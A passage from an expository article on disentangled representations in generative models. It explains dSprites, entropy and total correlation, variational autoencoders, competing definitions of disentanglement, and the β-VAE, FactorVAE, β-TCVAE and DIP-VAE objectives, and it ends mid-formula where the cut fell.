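# Disentangled representations in generative models: the one-unit-per-factor definition and how it is tested

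## Background: generative factors, latent units and variational autoencoders

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind, such as images. Many such models describe each image by a short list of numbers. Each position in the list is called a latent unit, because its value doesn't appear in the data. Researchers call the description disentangled when each unit responds to one underlying property of the image, such as an object's position or size, and hardly to the others. Disentanglement is a topic in representation learning, the part of machine learning that looks for ways to re-describe raw data so that later tasks become easier. Most experiments on it have used one family of models, the variational autoencoder.

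Disentangled representations are attractive partly because they are easier to interpret. If one unit stands for size, a person or a very simple classifier can read the size from it. In *β-VAE*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) also hoped that one representation could serve many tasks and make each of them faster to learn. They hoped too that a system which had separated the factors could handle new combinations of them, and theirs did so in a small way. After training on pictures of chairs, it drew an armchair on the round base of an office chair, which no training image contained. However, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 14,000 models and could not confirm that disentanglement lets a later task be learned from fewer examples.

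### dSprites and its factors

The usual test case is *dSprites* (2017), a set of 737,280 images that Higgins and colleagues built for their experiments. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues released it and described it as a "unit test" of disentanglement. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels, all black or white, and shows a single white square, ellipse or heart. The shapes come in 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, and the set contains every combination exactly once (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280).

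A generative factor is a property that varies across the data and helps determine each observation. The simulator is the program that turns factor values into an image. Higgins and colleagues write the process as x ~ Sim(v, w), where x is the image, v stands for the factors that vary independently and w for any that depend on one another. Independence means that the simulator can combine values freely. In their example, a simulator that draws a small green apple can also draw a small red one or a big green one. dSprites has no dependent factors because every combination of values occurs once, so knowing that the shape is a heart does not help predict its position.

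Matthey and colleagues added no noise to dSprites, so the factor values determine every pixel. Researchers use toy shapes like these because photographs come with no complete list of the factors that produced them, and without such a list it is hard to check whether a model has found the right ones. Rotation is not quite the same quantity for the three shapes in dSprites, though, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, an ellipse after a half turn, and a heart only after a full turn.

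Each image in this set consists of 4,096 pixel values, but five numbers are enough to redraw it. A representation is a function r(x) that turns the image x into another list of numbers, usually a much shorter one. The numbers in that list are the latent units z₁, z₂ and so on, also called latents, codes or dimensions. In the unsupervised setting, the model is trained on the images without the factor values. In one of their models, which had ten units, Higgins and colleagues found that unit 6 followed the horizontal position, unit 2 the vertical position and unit 1 the scale, while units 5 and 7 shared the rotation, apparently as its cosine and sine.

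The units can also encode the same information in a different way. Suppose one unit records the sum of the horizontal and vertical positions and another records their difference. Up to scaling, this is the same as turning the axes by 45 degrees. The two units together still determine both positions, but each now mixes two factors. This rotated code is about the simplest entangled representation that keeps all the information.

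### Entropy, mutual information, KL divergence and total correlation

To say how much a unit has to do with a factor, researchers borrow from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable before observing it:

H(v) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The result is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The 32 equally likely horizontal positions have an entropy of 5 bits, the three shapes have about 1.58 bits, and the five dSprites factors together have about 19.5 bits.

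Mutual information is the amount by which observing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v | z)

A unit that records the horizontal position exactly carries 5 bits about it and 0 bits about the vertical position. In the rotated code, the sum unit carries only about 0.72 bits about either position alone, although the sum and difference together carry all 10 bits about the two positions.

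The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the discrepancy between two probability distributions P and Q with densities p and q:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] dx

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions P and Q are identical. It is not a true distance, because exchanging P and Q generally changes its value (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026, *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*).

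Total correlation applies the KL divergence to the latent units themselves. It compares their joint distribution over the whole data set, q(z), with the product of their separate distributions:

TC(z) = D_KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) )

Total correlation is zero exactly when the units are independent. Two units that record the two dSprites positions separately have a total correlation of 0. If the units record the sum and the difference of the positions instead, it is about 1.44 bits, because each value restricts the other. When the sum takes its largest value, for example, the shape must be in one particular corner, so the difference must be zero. The correlation coefficient between the sum and the difference is still 0, because units can be uncorrelated without being independent. Two older methods of finding representations differ in which of these two properties they look for.

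### PCA and ICA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the low-dimensional subspace that fits a set of data points with the least squared error. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, show that this is equivalent to finding the projection that keeps the most variance, and that the leading eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix solve both problems. The resulting components are uncorrelated.

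Independent component analysis (ICA) models the data as a mixture of statistically independent, non-Gaussian sources and estimates the transformation that separates them. It therefore requires independence, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation.

PCA cannot distinguish the original code from the rotated one, because the two positions in dSprites have equal variance and every rotation of them gives uncorrelated coordinates. ICA can, because the coordinates are independent only along the original axes (or the same axes swapped or flipped). If the factors were Gaussian with equal variance, ICA could not distinguish the codes either, because the sum and difference of the factors would also be independent.

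All this assumes that someone has already extracted the positions, but a learning method has to start from pixels. When Higgins and colleagues ran PCA on their shapes, the first ten components accounted for only 60.8% of the variance, even though five factors fully determine the images. This is because the factors affect the pixels non-linearly. When a heart moves across the picture, different pixels light up, and a weighted sum of a few fixed templates describes that change poorly. Higgins and colleagues add that the independent components found by PCA or ICA do not generally align with the generative factors, so independence alone does not amount to disentanglement.

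### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which uses neural networks in place of PCA's linear maps. They cite an earlier result that PCA is the best-fitting solution of a model of the same general form, in which the map from latent units to data is linear and the variance of the Gaussian noise approaches zero.

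A VAE rests on an assumption about how the data arise. First, a vector z of latent values comes from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior. The usual prior is a standard normal, under which every unit has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the rest. Then an image comes from a distribution p(x | z) that depends on z. Ideally one would adjust the model until it gave the training images the highest possible probability. But the probability of an image is an integral over every vector that could have produced it,

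p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

and once p(x | z) contains a neural network, this integral has no practical exact solution. The VAE gets round the difficulty with a second network, which proposes likely latent values for each image.

The VAE that Higgins and colleagues used for dSprites has ten latent units. Its encoder passes an image's 4,096 pixels through two layers of 1,200 artificial neurons and outputs twenty numbers, a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each unit. These numbers define a distribution over possible latent vectors, q(z | x), so an image corresponds to a range of vectors rather than a single point.

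Next, the program draws one vector from this cloud:

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ · εⱼ

Here εⱼ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. Kingma and Welling call this way of sampling z the reparameterisation trick. Because all the randomness is in ε, z is a differentiable function of μ and σ, and the training procedure can compute how a small change in the encoder would change the result.

The decoder then takes the ten sampled numbers and outputs 4,096 probabilities, one for each pixel, that the pixel is white. Training adjusts both networks so as to raise the following score, averaged over the images:

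L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The expectation E is an average over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough when they trained on batches of 100 images.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. For black-and-white images, log p(x | z) is Σᵢ [xᵢ log yᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − yᵢ)], where xᵢ is 1 for a white pixel and 0 for a black one, and yᵢ is the decoder's probability that the pixel is white. A white pixel lowers the sum by about 0.11 if yᵢ is 0.9 and by about 0.69 if yᵢ is 0.5.

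The second term subtracts a penalty for moving the encoder's cloud away from the prior. With Gaussian distributions it has an exact formula:

D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

If a unit has mean 0 and variance 1 for every image, its penalty is zero, but its samples are pure noise and give the decoder no information about the image. A unit with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 specifies a value fairly precisely, and its penalty is about 2.3. Using a unit to carry information therefore lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds. Higgins and colleagues report that, after training, the most informative units in their model had the highest KL divergence from the prior, and the uninformative ones had a divergence close to zero.

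There is also a reason for combining the two terms in just this way. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive the identity

log p(x) = L(x) + D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x) )

where p(z | x) is the exact distribution of latent vectors given the image, which the encoder only approximates. Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, L(x) can never exceed log p(x), and for this reason L has the name evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Raising it approximately raises the probability of the data and at the same time brings the encoder closer to the exact distribution. To generate a new image after training, one needs only the decoder and ten random draws from the prior.

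The objective rewards good reconstructions from codes with a low KL penalty. It contains no term for shape, scale or any other factor, so a code that mixes the factors might do this well enough. When Higgins and colleagues trained a standard VAE on the 2D shapes, every unit but one encoded at least two factors. Their β-VAE keeps the same two terms but multiplies the KL penalty by a constant β, normally greater than 1.

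A trained VAE's encoder gives a distribution for each image, but most tests need a single vector, so the tester has to choose one as the representation. According to Locatello and colleagues, researchers usually take the means μ₁(x), μ₂(x) and so on, and ignore the variances. This mean representation is convenient because the same image always gets the same vector. During training, however, the decoder receives a noisy sample from the distribution, and the samples can have different properties from the means. For many of their models, Locatello and colleagues found a higher total correlation among the means than among the samples, plausibly because the noise masks weak dependencies that remain in the means.

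## What Bengio and Higgins each wrote, and what the definition requires

The usual definition of a disentangled representation comes from the introduction to *β-VAE*, where Higgins and colleagues describe a representation in which "single latent units are sensitive to changes in single generative factors" and "relatively invariant" to changes in the others. They credit this definition to a 2013 review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent. Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues write in *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation* (2024) that a close paraphrase of it was long the most widely accepted definition.

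In the preprint of their review, Bengio, Courville and Vincent never define disentanglement by single units, and they expect some factors to need more than one unit.

### What Bengio asked for

In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent want a representation to separate the underlying factors that produce the data. An image, for example, results from the interaction of light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces. Through this interaction, a shadow can create what looks like the edge of an object where there is none. The factors still tend to vary independently of each other, and only a few of them change from one moment to the next.

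Bengio and colleagues distinguish disentangling from invariance. A feature is invariant to a factor if it stays the same when the factor changes. Many image classifiers achieve this by pooling. For example, a unit may output the largest response of a pattern detector over a neighbourhood of the image, which indicates that the pattern is present but not where. Discarding the position helps with naming the object but hurts later tasks that depend on where the object is. Since one often can't tell in advance which factors will matter, Bengio and colleagues conclude that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible while "discarding as little information about the data as is practical".

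Higgins and colleagues also require invariance, but only of individual units. The size unit's value does not change with position, but another unit's does. The representation as a whole therefore need not lose any information, and to that extent the two texts agree.

Bengio and Higgins differ on how many units should represent a factor. In a passage on video, Bengio and colleagues write that some factors need "a group of numbers" instead of a single one. Their examples include the three coordinates of an object in space, and they expect the numbers in a group to change together. They also want representations to be distributed, so that each concept activates several features and each feature helps to represent many concepts. A concept such as "apple" can involve several factors, so this doesn't strictly contradict having one unit per factor, but it doesn't suggest it either. They come closest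 to the later wording when they remark that some abstract attributes respond only to very specific kinds of change in the input, but that passage is about abstraction and does not mention disentangling.

*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), which Bengio wrote alone, is a closer match and does define disentangling. By his definition, a representation disentangles the underlying factors if a simple transformation of it, such as a weighted sum, is enough to predict them. Ideally, the transformation uses only a few elements of the representation, though that may still mean more than one. A later learner could then concentrate on the few elements that bear on its task.

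Bengio also reports that two earlier groups of researchers had found hidden units that were particularly sensitive to one known factor and not very sensitive to others. One of the models was trained on Amazon customer reviews. Some of its units responded mainly to the type of product (book, video or music) and others to whether the review was positive or negative. The separation was never perfect, so the researchers measured how complete it was.

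Bengio described the one-unit pattern as something that people had observed in trained networks. Three years later, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) made it an aim, writing in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* that they "wish to learn" a representation of this kind. *β-VAE* uses almost the same words as a definition. Both papers cite Bengio's review, but the idea of one feature for each factor is older than all three. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, trace it back at least to a 1992 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

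### Three properties

In 2018 Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer divided disentanglement into three properties. A representation is modular if each latent unit carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor is encoded in a single unit, and explicit if a simple predictor can recover the factor values from it. At almost the same time, Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed the same three properties under other names: "disentanglement" for modularity, "completeness" for compactness and "informativeness" for explicitness. They therefore use "disentanglement" for only one part of what most authors mean by the word.

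The definition in *β-VAE* is mainly a statement of modularity. Its condition applies to units and doesn't guarantee that each factor has a unit of its own, although the word "single", which occurs twice, suggests compactness. For example, a code for dSprites in which all ten units copy the horizontal position meets the definition, because every unit is sensitive to one factor and insensitive to the others. But this code is as far from compact as possible, and it loses size, shape and all the other factors.

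Almudévar and colleagues similarly object that, under the usual wording, a factor could change without its unit changing. Some authors reverse the wording, so that a change in one factor must change one unit, but then a unit could change when no factor has. Neither version ensures that the representation registers every change in a factor. For example, a unit that records only whether the shape is in the left or right half of the image is sensitive to horizontal position alone, but it carries just 1 of the 5 bits needed to specify that position.

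Higgins and colleagues plainly wanted more than this. When they introduce their own score for disentanglement, they explain that a representation with the factors in separate units should allow even a very simple linear classifier to work robustly. A classifier for the shape of an object, for example, should do equally well when the size or colour varies. This is explicitness. On the other hand, they ask for separation only among the factors that vary independently. The dependent factors may remain entangled with one another, provided that they occupy different units from the independent ones. (If factors are correlated, modularity itself needs restating, because a unit that records the type of a fruit also carries information about its colour.)

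### "Relatively invariant" and the strict form

The definition sets no limit on how much a unit can respond to a second factor while still counting as relatively invariant to it. It also gives no way to compare changes in different factors, such as a shift of one pixel and a turn of nine degrees, and it leaves open whether the invariance must hold for every image or only on average.

A unit's average value can hide the effect of a factor. Suppose a unit's value is the horizontal position, measured from the centre, when the shape is a heart, and minus that position when the shape is a square. Averaged over all positions, the value is zero for both shapes, so the average shows no effect of shape. But replacing an off-centre heart with a square in the same position changes the value's sign. The plots in the 2016 paper by Higgins and colleagues show averages of this type, such as each unit's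 mean value at every position, taken over all shapes, rotations and sizes.

The strict form of the definition removes this vagueness. If v₁, …, v_K are the factors, it requires

z_π(k) = h_k(v_k) for every k

where π is a reordering of the units and each h_k is an invertible function of one factor. Any units left over carry no information. Each of the K units then depends on exactly one factor, each factor affects exactly one unit, and no factor value gets lost. The remaining freedom is mostly harmless: one may list the units in another order, reverse their signs or stretch their scales.

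A code of this form is fully modular and compact, but it is explicit only if the functions h_k are simple. A unit could store the 32 horizontal positions in a scrambled order, with 17 for the first position, 5 for the second and so on. That function is invertible, but a linear predictor could not recover the position from the unit.

### Four codes

Let x be the horizontal position of a shape and s its size. In this example x is a factor, not an image. The two factors are independent standard normal variables. A perfect code is z₁ = x and z₂ = s.

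The rotated code turns these two axes by 30 degrees:

z₁ = x cos 30° + s sin 30° ≈ 0.87x + 0.50s

z₂ = −x sin 30° + s cos 30° ≈ −0.50x + 0.87s

If the shape moves by one standard deviation, z₁ changes by 0.87 and z₂ by −0.50. Position accounts for 75% of the variance of z₁ and size for the other 25%. In terms of mutual information, z₁ carries 1 bit about the position and about 0.21 bits about the size. The code is therefore neither modular nor compact. It is still explicit, because a weighted sum of the units returns each factor exactly:

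x = z₁ cos 30° − z₂ sin 30°

s = z₁ sin 30° + z₂ cos 30°

The two units are also independent of each other. Their covariance is −cos 30° sin 30° + sin 30° cos 30° = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence. The total correlation is therefore 0, just as it is for the perfect code. (The sum and difference of the two dSprites positions were not independent, because those positions are uniform rather than normal.)

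This is why Higgins and colleagues insist that a representation with independent units need not be disentangled. The units can be independent of one another while each still mixes several factors. In this example, the units are independent at every angle of rotation, but they line up with position and size only at multiples of 90 degrees. Higgins and colleagues therefore reject correlations among the units as a measure of disentanglement. Bengio and colleagues doubted independent component analysis for a different reason. They thought it unlikely that a linear transformation could relate the true factors of complex data to the observations. But rotation would remain a problem for a non-linear method, which could extract x and s from the pixels and still output them rotated.

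The angle also gives "relatively" a concrete meaning. Most people would presumably accept z₁ as a position unit at 5 degrees, where size accounts for only 0.8% of its variance, but they might not at 30 degrees. The definition doesn't specify a maximum angle.

The third code stores an angle θ as two numbers, z₁ = cos θ and z₂ = sin θ. Both units depend only on the rotation, so the code is modular. It isn't compact, because neither unit determines the angle by itself. A cosine of 0.5 fits both 60° and 300°, and you need the sine to tell them apart. If θ takes 40 equally spaced values starting at 0°, it has an entropy of 5.32 bits, and the cosine alone carries 4.37 of them. Each unit's sensitivity also varies with the angle. Near 0°, the cosine hardly changes as the object turns, while the sine changes fastest.

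It makes sense to use two units for an angle, because its cosine and sine change smoothly all the way round the circle. A single number that identifies the angle has to jump somewhere, even though images at neighbouring angles, such as 359° and 1°, are nearly the same.

The fourth code packs two factors into one unit. Number the 32 columns and 32 rows of dSprites positions from 0 to 31, and let

z₁ = 32 × column + row

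The unit z₁ has 1,024 possible values, one for each combination of column and row. Dividing the value by 32 gives the column as the quotient and the row as the remainder. The code is compact because a single unit carries each factor, but it is not modular because the same unit carries both. It isn't explicit either, because a linear predictor cannot compute a remainder. How sensitive the unit appears to be to the row depends on the measure. Moving to the next column changes z₁ by 32, while moving to the next row changes it by 1. The row therefore accounts for only 0.1% of the unit's variance, which makes the unit look almost invariant to it, yet the unit carries 5 bits about the row, as many as about the column.

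| Code | Modular? | Compact? | Can a linear predictor read the factors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotated by 30° | No | No | Yes |
| Cosine and sine of an angle | Yes | No | It can read the cosine and sine, but not the angle in degrees |
| Two factors in one unit | No | Yes | It can read the column almost exactly, but hardly the row |

### Rotation in the showcase model

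The models that Higgins and colleagues presented in *β-VAE* and in their 2016 paper both used two units for rotation. They trained the 2016 model on the same shapes, with β = 4. Units 7 and 5 encoded horizontal and vertical position, and unit 4 encoded scale. Units 2 and 9 again seemed to encode the cosine and sine of the rotation. Higgins and colleagues describe the result as good but not perfect. It comes close to meeting the definition as they word it, but it fails the strict form because rotation does not have a single unit.

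The rotation units are not strictly modular either. As the shape makes one full turn, they go through one cycle for a heart, two for an ellipse and four for a square. After a quarter turn they have returned to their starting values for the square but not for the heart, so their values depend on the shape as well as the angle. This is hard to avoid, because the model receives only the image and the three shapes differ in their symmetry.

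No unit was devoted to shape. Higgins and colleagues did not include shape in the four factors they tested, and they left discrete factors to later work. Since the other five units carried almost no information, any information the model kept about shape must have been in the units for position, scale and rotation.

They add that the position units were not guaranteed to follow the horizontal and vertical axes, although they found this alignment very common in practice.

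### The symmetry-group definition

In the 2018 paper, Higgins and colleagues propose a definition that starts from changes in the world. They had found little agreement on what counts as a factor, or on whether a factor may occupy several dimensions. They borrow the idea of a symmetry from physics, where it means a transformation that leaves certain properties of a thing unchanged. For example, an apple is still an apple after it is moved from a table to a bag. A set of transformations forms a group if combining any two gives another in the set, each can be undone by one in the set, and the set includes the transformation that changes nothing.

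Their example is a grid world with one object, which can move left, right, up and down and can change its hue in steps around a colour circle. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other, so every move is always possible and reversible. With N columns, N rows and N hues, this world has N³ states. Its symmetry group is a direct product of three subgroups,

G = G_x × G_y × G_c

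for horizontal moves, vertical moves and changes of colour. In a direct product, one can apply transformations from different subgroups in any order with the same result.

Let f be the function that takes a state w of the world to its representation, by way of the image and the encoder. The representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if it meets three conditions:

1. Each transformation g in the group also acts on the representations.
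2. The two actions match, so that f(g · w) = g · f(w). Moving the object and then encoding the image gives the same result as encoding the image first and then applying the corresponding move to the code.
3. The representation divides into parts, one for each subgroup, and each subgroup changes only its own part.

The parts may have any number of dimensions. One function that qualifies is

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N))

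where x, y and c are the column, the row and the hue. Each of these three complex numbers amounts to a cosine and a sine, so the code has six real units in three pairs. A step to the right turns the first pair by 360/N degrees and leaves the other four units alone. The code in cosines and sines is therefore disentangled under this definition. Because turning a pair is a linear operation, the code also meets a stronger version, which Higgins and colleagues call linear disentanglement. They expect an agent with such a representation to learn more easily how its world changes.

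They also trained CCI-VAE, a later variant of β-VAE, on pictures of a grid world. The model learned one unit for the column, one for the row and one for the colour, each roughly proportional to the value it recorded. But the units did not preserve the grid world's circular structure. The first and last columns, which are neighbours there, were at opposite ends of the column unit's range, so the code meets the definition only approximately.

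In three dimensions, the result of two rotations depends on their order. If an arrow points straight up, a quarter turn about the east–west axis can lay it flat, pointing north, and a quarter turn about the north–south axis then leaves it pointing north. In the opposite order, the same turns leave it pointing east. The group of 3D rotations is therefore not a direct product of rotations about three axes. For this reason, the definition puts the whole orientation into one part of the representation instead of giving each axis its own part, though orientation can still be separate from colour.

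Whether a code is disentangled also depends on the chosen decomposition. If all changes of position form a single subgroup, a code needs only one part for position and one for colour, and it may mix row and column freely. Higgins and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied a useful decomposition, but they suggest that an agent might discover one by acting and noticing what stays the same. Bengio had made a related suggestion in 2013, that the underlying factors might be those one can control separately.

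The parts need not line up with single units either, and as a result the rotated code passes. It has the form

(z₁, z₂) = x · (cos 30°, −sin 30°) + s · (sin 30°, cos 30°)

Changing the object's position moves the code only along the first direction, and changing its size moves the code only along the second. The code is therefore disentangled under the 2018 definition but entangled under the one in *β-VAE*. Higgins and colleagues say that the parts can lie at any angle to the coordinate axes. Yet they also say that their definition preserves modularity, which they describe as a property of single dimensions. The definition does preserve modularity for the parts, but this does not guarantee that the object's size can be read from one particular unit.

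### Should compactness be required?

Ridgeway and Mozer's 2018 paper describes a clear disagreement over compactness, the property that each factor has one unit. Most of the recent models and disentanglement scores at the time were built on the assumption that representations should be compact. Many other models allowed a factor to occupy several units. Ridgeway and Mozer named compactness but did not require it, since the score they proposed also allowed several units per factor.

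The case for compactness is largely practical. As Almudévar and colleagues point out, a person with a compact code can change a factor in a generated image by adjusting one unit, and can predict the factor from that unit alone. If the code instead represents an angle by its cosine and sine, the person has to adjust both together, because most pairs of numbers are not the cosine and sine of any angle.

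The argument against compactness, the requirement that a single unit encode each factor, is that some factors do not fit naturally into one number. Bengio and colleagues gave the example of position in space, and an angle is another. Compactness seems reasonable for size, whose values lie along a line, but it forces the code for an angle to jump at some point where the images change smoothly.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of factors. If horizontal and vertical position count as two factors, a code with one unit for each is compact, and a code that records their sum and difference is neither compact nor modular. If position counts as a single factor with two coordinates, both codes are modular but neither is compact.

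## How beta-VAE training is meant to separate the factors

Like the ELBO, the β-VAE objective has no term for any factor. If the units align with the factors, the alignment must be a side effect of limiting how much the code can carry. Higgins and colleagues explained the effect by the independence of the factors. Later analyses put more weight on the independent noise that the encoder adds to each unit, a technical choice found in almost every VAE.

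### From a limit to a price

Higgins and colleagues start from a constrained problem. The model should reconstruct its images as well as possible while the KL term stays below a limit ε:

maximise E[log p(x | z)] subject to D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) < ε

The usual way to handle such a constraint is to move it into the objective with a multiplier β ≥ 0. The result is the Lagrangian:

F = E[log p(x | z)] − β [ D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) − ε ]

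Multiplying out the bracket gives a term βε, which is never negative. Dropping it therefore leaves a lower bound on F, and this bound is the β-VAE objective:

L_β(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − β D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

With β = 1, the β-VAE objective is the ordinary ELBO. At the optimum, β is the rate at which the best possible reconstruction term improves as ε, the limit on the KL divergence, increases. In practice, researchers fix β rather than ε, and training settles where a further increase in the divergence would no longer improve reconstruction enough to offset the β-weighted penalty.

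Higgins and colleagues reason that setting β above 1 should separate the factors because a model with little capacity, but under pressure to reconstruct, has to find the most efficient code. They hypothesise that this code will give the factors separate units, since the images come from independent factors and the KL term favours independent units. The argument is loose where they describe the KL term as encouraging independence among the units given an image, because an encoder that outputs a separate mean and variance for each unit has that property at any β. Independence across the whole data set is a stronger requirement, but even that does not exclude the rotated code.

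Higgins and colleagues found that their disentanglement score rises and then falls as β grows. When β is too low, the model has spare capacity and learns an entangled code. If β is too high, the code has less capacity than the factors require, so the model has to encode several of them together. Models with more latent units needed a higher β. To compare settings, they use the normalised value βM/N, where M is the number of units and N the number of input values. This is about 0.01 for their dSprites model, which has β = 4. The unnormalised β was 5 for chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities.

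No formula gives the right β in advance. Higgins and colleagues choose it using some factor labels, or by looking at how the decoded images change as each unit is varied. Training uses no labels, but some knowledge of the factors can enter through this choice.

A high β also blurs reconstructions, and the model may drop factors that change only a few pixels. The sharpest reconstructions often came from entangled models, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to disentanglement.

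### What the KL term penalises

As before, q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. For any image and code,

log [q(z | x) / p(z)] = log [q(z | x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z)]

and averaging both sides splits the KL term in two:

E_x[ D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) ] = I(x; z) + D_KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use this split to explain the blurring. Moving q(z) towards the prior encourages independent units, but β also multiplies I(x; z), the information that the code carries about the image. Suppose a unit records a standard normal factor with noise of standard deviation 0.1, scaled so that the total variance is 1. Then q(z) equals the prior, and the whole penalty of about 2.3 nats is mutual information. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Raising β can therefore only make this unit noisier,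 not more independent.

The prior treats the units as independent, so the divergence of q(z) from it splits again:

D_KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) = TC(z) + Σⱼ D_KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, attribute the success of β-VAE to the total correlation, TC(z). Both teams therefore raise the price of this term alone. Kim and Mnih's method, FactorVAE, maximises

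E_x[L(x)] − γ TC(z)

where L(x) is the ordinary ELBO. The difficulty is computing TC(z), because q(z) is a mixture with one component for every training image. Kim and Mnih estimate it with a second network, the discriminator. They encode a batch of 64 images and then shuffle the values of each unit separately across the batch. Shuffling keeps each unit's own distribution but destroys the dependence between units. The discriminator learns to estimate the probability D(z) that a vector is unshuffled, and the average of log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over unshuffled vectors approximates the total correlation. The estimates were consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell during training, and it fell further when γ was higher.

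Chen and colleagues call their method β-TCVAE. It maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − I(x; z) − β TC(z) − Σⱼ D_KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

The ELBO already contains the total correlation once, so this is the FactorVAE objective with β = 1 + γ. The methods differ in how they estimate it. For a code zᵢ from a batch of M images out of N, Chen and colleagues use

log q(zᵢ) ≈ log [ (1/NM) Σⱼ q(zᵢ | xⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over the batch. This estimate is biased, but it needs no second network. Neither method can rely on total correlation alone. As Kim and Mnih point out, it is zero for a code that ignores the image altogether, so the model must also reconstruct well.

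Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, use a simpler penalty in their method, DIP-VAE. Instead of matching the whole of q(z) to the prior, they match its covariance matrix, which has the variances of the units on its diagonal and the covariances between units elsewhere. For a standard normal prior, the target is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Locatello and colleagues write the objective of the first version, DIP-VAE-I, as

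E_x[L(x)] − λ_od Σ_{i≠j} (Cov[μ(x)]ᵢⱼ)² − λ_d Σᵢ (Cov[μ(x)]ᵢᵢ − 1)²

DIP-VAE-II replaces the covariance of the means with that of the sampled codes. The two matrices are closely related:

Cov[z] = Cov[μ(x)] + E_x[diag σ²(x)]

The noise adds only to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so the two versions of DIP-VAE treat correlations between units alike and differ only over variances. DIP-VAE-I pushes the mean of every unit to vary across the data. Kumar and colleagues warn that this can split one factor over several units if there are more units than factors. DIP-VAE-II lets a spare unit reach a variance of 1 through noise alone. Unlike a total correlation penalty, neither version penalises dependence between units whose covariance is zero, such as units that encode the sum and difference of the two dSprites positions.

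### Adding capacity gradually

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, replace the fixed price with a target C for the KL term:

E[log p(x | z)] − γ | D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) − C |

"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" sets γ to 1,000, which keeps the divergence close to C. On dSprites, it raises C steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. The model therefore starts with almost no capacity but ends with enough for sharp reconstructions. The paper's examples from a coloured version of dSprites show position, size, shape, rotation and colour changing separately.

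To see which factors a model would encode first, they also trained a decoder on the true dSprites factors, with a learned amount of noise on each one. Below 5 nats, only the two positions got through, in equal shares. Size began to appear at about 6 nats. The reconstructions had the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place is very costly in likelihood. (These figures overstate the information in the code. All five factors together have an entropy of only 13.5 nats, so at 23.8 nats at least 10 must come from the mismatch between q(z) and the prior.)

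Burgess and colleagues suspected that these unequal contributions also help align the units with the factors. To exploit the inequality, a model has to encode some factors more precisely than others, and an encoder with independent noise can only set precision separately for each unit.

### Why the objective allows rotation

The penalties described so far do not explain the alignment by themselves. The earlier code rotates a normally distributed position and size by 30 degrees. If its noise rotates too, the mutual information stays the same, the units remain independent, and each unit is still standard normal, so every part of the KL term is unchanged. The same can happen with uniform factors, since a non-linear encoder can first stretch each factor into a normal variable and then rotate the result.

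Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, prove the general result. Let the prior be a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, and let the encoder's distribution have mean μ(x) and covariance matrix S(x). For any rotation R, change the encoder and decoder as follows:

μ(x) → R μ(x), S(x) → R S(x) Rᵀ, p(x | z) → p(x | Rᵀz)

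The new decoder undoes the rotation before generating the image, so the reconstruction term stays the same. The KL term stays the same too, because the prior is identical in all directions. So L_β has the same value for the original and the rotated model, whatever β is.

What β does control is overlap. Mathieu and colleagues show that, for Gaussian priors and encoders, training with L_β is equivalent, apart from the scale of the code, to training with

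L(x) + ((β − 1)/2) log det S(x)

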